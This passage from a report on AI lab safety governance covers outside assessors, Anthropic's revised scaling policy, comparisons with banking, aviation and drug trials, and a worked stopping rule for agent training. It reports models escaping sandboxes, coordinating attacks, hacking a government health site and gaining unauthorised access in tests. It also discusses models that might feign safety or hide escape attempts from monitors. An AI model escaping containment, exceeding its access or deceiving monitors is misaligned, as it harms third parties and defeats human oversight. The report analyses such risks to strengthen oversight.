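The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders rarely see. METR can decide what to look for within the training run. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers.

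Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

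OpenAI replied that such assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its caution is partly justified, because an assessor who could read everything might leak trade secrets or details of security flaws. But Altman's promise in September did not include these limits.

The choice of topics may be a bigger problem than Slack because, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had wanted to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Such a review could have shown how often staff saw a warning and carried on, which a board committee can't easily learn from managers. Transluce may come closer to this kind of review in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect decisions to release models.

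OpenAI also chose the assessors and negotiated the scope of each agreement. Assessors chosen this way are better than none, but they have some of the same incentives as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down. The committee could reduce these conflicts by choosing the next assessors itself and having them report to it directly.

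### Anthropic's changed promise and its trust

Anthropic used to promise to pause development of a model if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

The argument for the change is serious. If Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies might build the most capable models, and the pause would do the public little good. But the new condition removes the promise to pause when competition is closest and managers are most tempted to take risks. Credit Suisse cut the deposits it required from Archegos under similar pressure from a competitor. Anthropic would also judge its own lead.

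The change tests Anthropic's governance as well as its policy. Under the earlier version of the policy, the board had to approve any revision and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no public account of what the trustees advised. They may have agreed that a promise to stop unilaterally had become pointless, or objected without success.

The trust's documented actions are mainly appointments of directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Vas Narasimhan in 2026. It is not known to have removed a director or opposed the release of a model. This is roughly what one would expect from a body whose main power is to choose directors, and the public record doesn't show whether the trustees have influenced decisions in private.

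Anthropic's models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI's attack more serious because its agents coordinated with each other and found previously unknown flaws in the sandbox, while Anthropic's incidents came from mistakes in setting up the tests. It is unknown what the trust or the board's safety committee heard about them beforehand.

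### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind's internal councils have left even less of a public record. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public, but it didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Critics, including dozens of British politicians, accused the company of breaking a promise it made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google disputed this. The public record does not show whether either council reviewed the model before its release or asked for the report sooner.

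More is known about one failure of internal review at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from the company's chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. The reviewers had the passage in front of them, so they did not lack information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

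## How far the comparisons hold for AI labs

Meta's reviewers read the company's chatbot rules and still approved them, much as Credit Suisse's committee saw the figures on Archegos and still took no action. AI companies can clearly fail as firms in other industries have, but they differ from banks, aircraft makers and drug companies in ways that affect what a safety committee can do. Most of these differences make the committee's job harder, though a few make it easier.

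### No agreed measure of danger

A data monitoring committee in a drug trial counts deaths, and airlines can count accidents and near misses. AI labs mostly measure what a model can do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes, and nobody can reliably convert that into a probability of disaster. The FAA also decides what rate of catastrophic accidents is acceptable, while Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly said how much risk it would accept. A company still accepts some risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how much.

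This makes an AI safety committee more like a bank's risk committee than a trial's monitoring committee. Credit Suisse's estimates of its potential losses also depended on assumptions, and the danger from Archegos looked smaller after the bank switched to a milder scenario.

AI labs have one advantage in that they can copy a model exactly and run the same test thousands of times. A second team could therefore check the first team's results within days, like the engineers who checked the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The main complication is that future models might only pretend to be safe during tests, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) warn in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The Gujarat engineers didn't face this problem, because measuring a chimney's emissions doesn't change them.

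### Harm before release, and harm nobody can pay for

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and hacked into an Australian government health website. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A veto over releases could not have prevented this hack or the Hugging Face attack.

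Drug companies are the best comparison here because their products, like AI models, can hurt people before they go on sale, so a committee monitors the trial while it runs. Patients in most trials have agreed to take a risk, whereas the Australian government had not. An AI lab therefore has at least as much reason to let a committee monitor training and internal use.

The harm could also be more than a company can pay for. Silicon Valley Bank showed that banks have a version of this problem. Google or Meta could pay for a very large accident, but no company could compensate people for the irreversible loss of control that Christiano fears. As in the release example, this strengthens the case for a veto and for penalties that can be imposed before a disaster.

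### Faster products and fewer experts

The time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to David Robinson, who led work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). A large US bank's risk committee has to meet only once a quarter. Boeing's review of its part-removal instructions was unfinished after six months, and an AI lab working at that pace might still be studying a model after replacing it. A committee can keep up better if it agrees on limits in advance and lets staff apply them between meetings.

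Frequent releases also mean that a lab loses less each time it refuses to release a model. Holding back one of several models a year is more like rejecting a batch of a drug than cancelling an aircraft. But a rival may get ahead during even a short delay, so managers may not see the loss as small. A lab can also find out quickly whether a new safeguard works, as an airline can with a new checklist.

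AI labs have a harder time finding people to serve on the committee. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier say the relevant expertise is scarce and expect companies to struggle to recruit qualified people full-time. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have had to look for advisers to a planned standards body among people who already work with the labs. The possible scientific advisers included Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors. The names appear in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of a report by the news site The Information, which said that some candidates had not yet heard from the companies.

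Other industries manage with overseers who are not fully independent. Many doctors who monitor drug trials have worked with drug companies, and the nuclear operators' institute used inspectors from its member companies. But an AI lab has far fewer people to choose from for its safety committee, so it matters more who appoints and pays them.

### No equivalent of a bank examiner or the FAA

Bank supervisors read risk committees' minutes, and the FAA can ground an aircraft. No US agency has comparable powers over AI models. The White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how the administration would monitor the companies that signed the accord. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but people in the industry doubt that it has enough expertise or money, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By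 Early 2027* (2026).

This difference probably weakens the comparison most. The clothing buyers in Bangladesh and the regulators in Gujarat and at Peach Bottom could all punish firms that ignored problems. But supervision can fail, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank and Boeing, where supervisors missed serious problems.

Governments can also change this difference. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for an AI regulator. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and after release, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. But the government has not yet published a draft law or said how large the penalties would be, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

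### What researchers have proposed

Schuett proposes applying the three lines model to AI companies, with research leads as the first line, risk and legal staff as the second, and internal auditors as the third. When he wrote, large technology companies already had risk teams and auditors, but those staff mostly neglected the dangers of AI to society. Research labs usually had no risk teams or auditors.

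He argues that outside auditors can't replace internal ones, because they may lack context and see the company only at one moment, and a company may not want to show them unfinished research. An internal auditor at OpenAI might have noticed that the company was not running its monitoring software on its hacking tests.

Schuett and colleagues examine a different body, an ethics board that could advise directors, review releases or hear from whistleblowers. Members of an internal board can get information more easily, but managers can dissolve the board. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, as it does for the decisions of Meta's Oversight Board on posts. Even then, the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores the board is a claim for breach of contract.

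The board's procedures can weaken it too. If decisions need too large a majority, the board may be unable to act, and if only the company can call an emergency meeting, members may meet too late. Schuett and colleagues say a company should not be able to remove members because of a decision they made. They also warn that part-time members may not have time to review a company's risk management properly. Axon's former ethics board had only two official meetings a year. A board can make things worse if other teams rely on it and test less carefully.

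OpenAI's safety committee is close to an external committee, since it belongs to the nonprofit and a contract gives it a veto. It has asked for a delay twice, which is encouraging, but the dates of those requests are not public, so it may have made them before the contract.

Campos and colleagues propose a method that borrows from nuclear power and aviation. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable. To illustrate the format, they use a limit of a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would then work out which test results suggest that a model could exceed the limit, and how good the safeguards would have to be in that case. If a model produced those results, the company would have to meet that standard for safeguards. They think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk.

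Some parts of these proposals have better support than others.

| Proposal | Evidence from other industries | What is uncertain for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors who report to the board (Schuett) | Studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud | Whether auditors could recognise dangerous behaviour in a new model |
| Expert members (Schuett and colleagues) | Banks that chose to have a risk committee had fewer bad loans when more members were experts | Whether companies can find enough experts without ties to a lab |
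| Binding decisions (Schuett and colleagues) | Meta agreed to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on posts | Whether a company would obey when a delay costs far more than restoring a post |
| Limits set in advance (Campos and colleagues) | Drug trials use them routinely, but Credit Suisse kept raising its limits | Whether test results are a good guide to real danger |

Schuett says even good evidence might not apply to AI companies, because they do more research than most firms and people can use their products in many more ways.

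### A stopping rule for a training run

An AI lab could adapt the limits used in drug trials to decide when to stop training a model. Suppose a lab is about to train agents on computer tasks inside a sandbox. Before it starts, the lab and its safety committee agree on three rules. (The numbers are invented.)

1. If an agent gets into any computer outside the sandbox, training stops immediately.
2. At each of five checkpoints, staff from outside the training team examine a random 10,000 tasks and count the attempts to get out. Training stops if they find 19 or more.
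3. Once the model can complete half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, training continues only if the monitoring software catches all of 300 fake escape attempts that testers have hidden in the records.

The second rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the lab has decided that it can safely handle 10 attempts per 10,000 tasks. If that is the true rate and the attempts are independent, the count will typically vary by about three, the square root of 10, so a limit of 11 would often stop training needlessly. With a limit of 19, the chance of at least one false alarm in five checks is about 3.5%. A single check would detect a tripled rate about 99% of the time, but a doubled rate only 62% of the time. Lowering the limit to 16 would raise that 62% to 84%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm over the five checks to 22%. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial over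 harm, so the committee might reasonably choose the lower limit.

The third rule tests the safeguards, as Campos and colleagues recommend. The drug company manager used a similar method when he slipped weak samples into his laboratory's work. If the software misses at least 1% of escape attempts, it has at most about a 5% chance of catching all 300 fake ones. But real attempts may be harder to spot.

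AI training differs from a drug trial in two ways. First, a drug stays the same throughout a trial, so each review of the data can include the earlier deaths. Training changes the model, so a reassuring result at the first checkpoint is weak evidence about the model at the fourth. Second, a drug company can't see its trial's results, whereas an AI lab can watch the training and might raise the limit when the count gets close to it. To make that harder, the lab could give the rules to a regulator before training begins and agree to report any change.

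For the rules to work, the lab would need complete records of what its agents do and a definition of an escape attempt that different reviewers would apply consistently. It would also need evidence that the number of attempts is related to danger. Deaths in a trial are the harm itself, but escape attempts are only a warning sign, and a model that had learned to hide them would produce a low count. A high count would therefore be a good reason to stop, but the lab could rely much less on a low count as a reason to continue.

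Campos and colleagues argue that companies can do most of the preparation before training, including predicting which safeguards they will need, so that the rules cause little delay. But they also say companies have few ways to reduce the most serious risks. Staying within a limit may therefore mean not making the model more capable, which managers will find much harder to accept than another round of tests.

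### The labs' planned standards body

A lab that stops training because of its own rules may lose ground to a lab that has none. A shared standard would reduce this problem. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with other labs (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

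The body would support outside testing before models are released, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. Certification could help because the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The companies have not decided whether the body should test models itself.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers. But FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. The labs originally wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, no one has said how the new body would enforce its standards. Every US nuclear operator belonged to the nuclear operators' institute, which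 could influence their insurance premiums and was backed by a regulator that could close plants. The AI body has no announced penalties and is not expected to cover Meta at first.

Some people in the industry also worry that the body could shut out competitors, especially developers who let anyone download their models. That is a reasonable concern about any standard that three of the largest companies write.

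### Who should police the labs

President Trump favours self-regulation, partly because he thinks rapid development is the key to beating China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta also wants each company to be responsible for its own products, without an industry body or a government in charge.

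Ayres and Braithwaite made the best argument for self-regulation, which is that companies know their own operations better than outside regulators do and can act faster. These advantages matter more when a new model may arrive within weeks. But Ayres and Braithwaite also expected companies to reject expensive safety advice, and the early record of Responsible Care suggests they were right.

Others want the law to back up companies' own controls. Robinson called the accord "no substitute for hard law". OpenAI signed the accord, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called for government standards and a regulator. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, notes that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden.

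The evidence from other industries favours this position, but how well a law works depends on what it requires. US banks that had to add a risk committee did not become measurably safer. A law would probably achieve more if it included Ayres and Braithwaite's duty to report overruled advice and let a regulator act on the reports.

A more pessimistic view is that no internal body can withstand competition. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said in May 2026 that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*). Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, warned that companies could unduly pressure both internal teams and the outside evaluators they hire. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports this view. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against its strongest version, though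 delaying one release is much easier than stopping for a year while rivals continue.

Dario Amodei wants companies to slow down together, but has said this could break US antitrust law unless the government grants an exemption. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The accord says the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests this provision could be the accord's most important part if it works as the exemption Amodei wants. It is unclear whether a voluntary document would protect the companies in court. Without such an agreement, a safety committee might still catch a poorly isolated test or delay a release by a few weeks, but it would struggle to keep a company out of a race that its managers believed they had to win.
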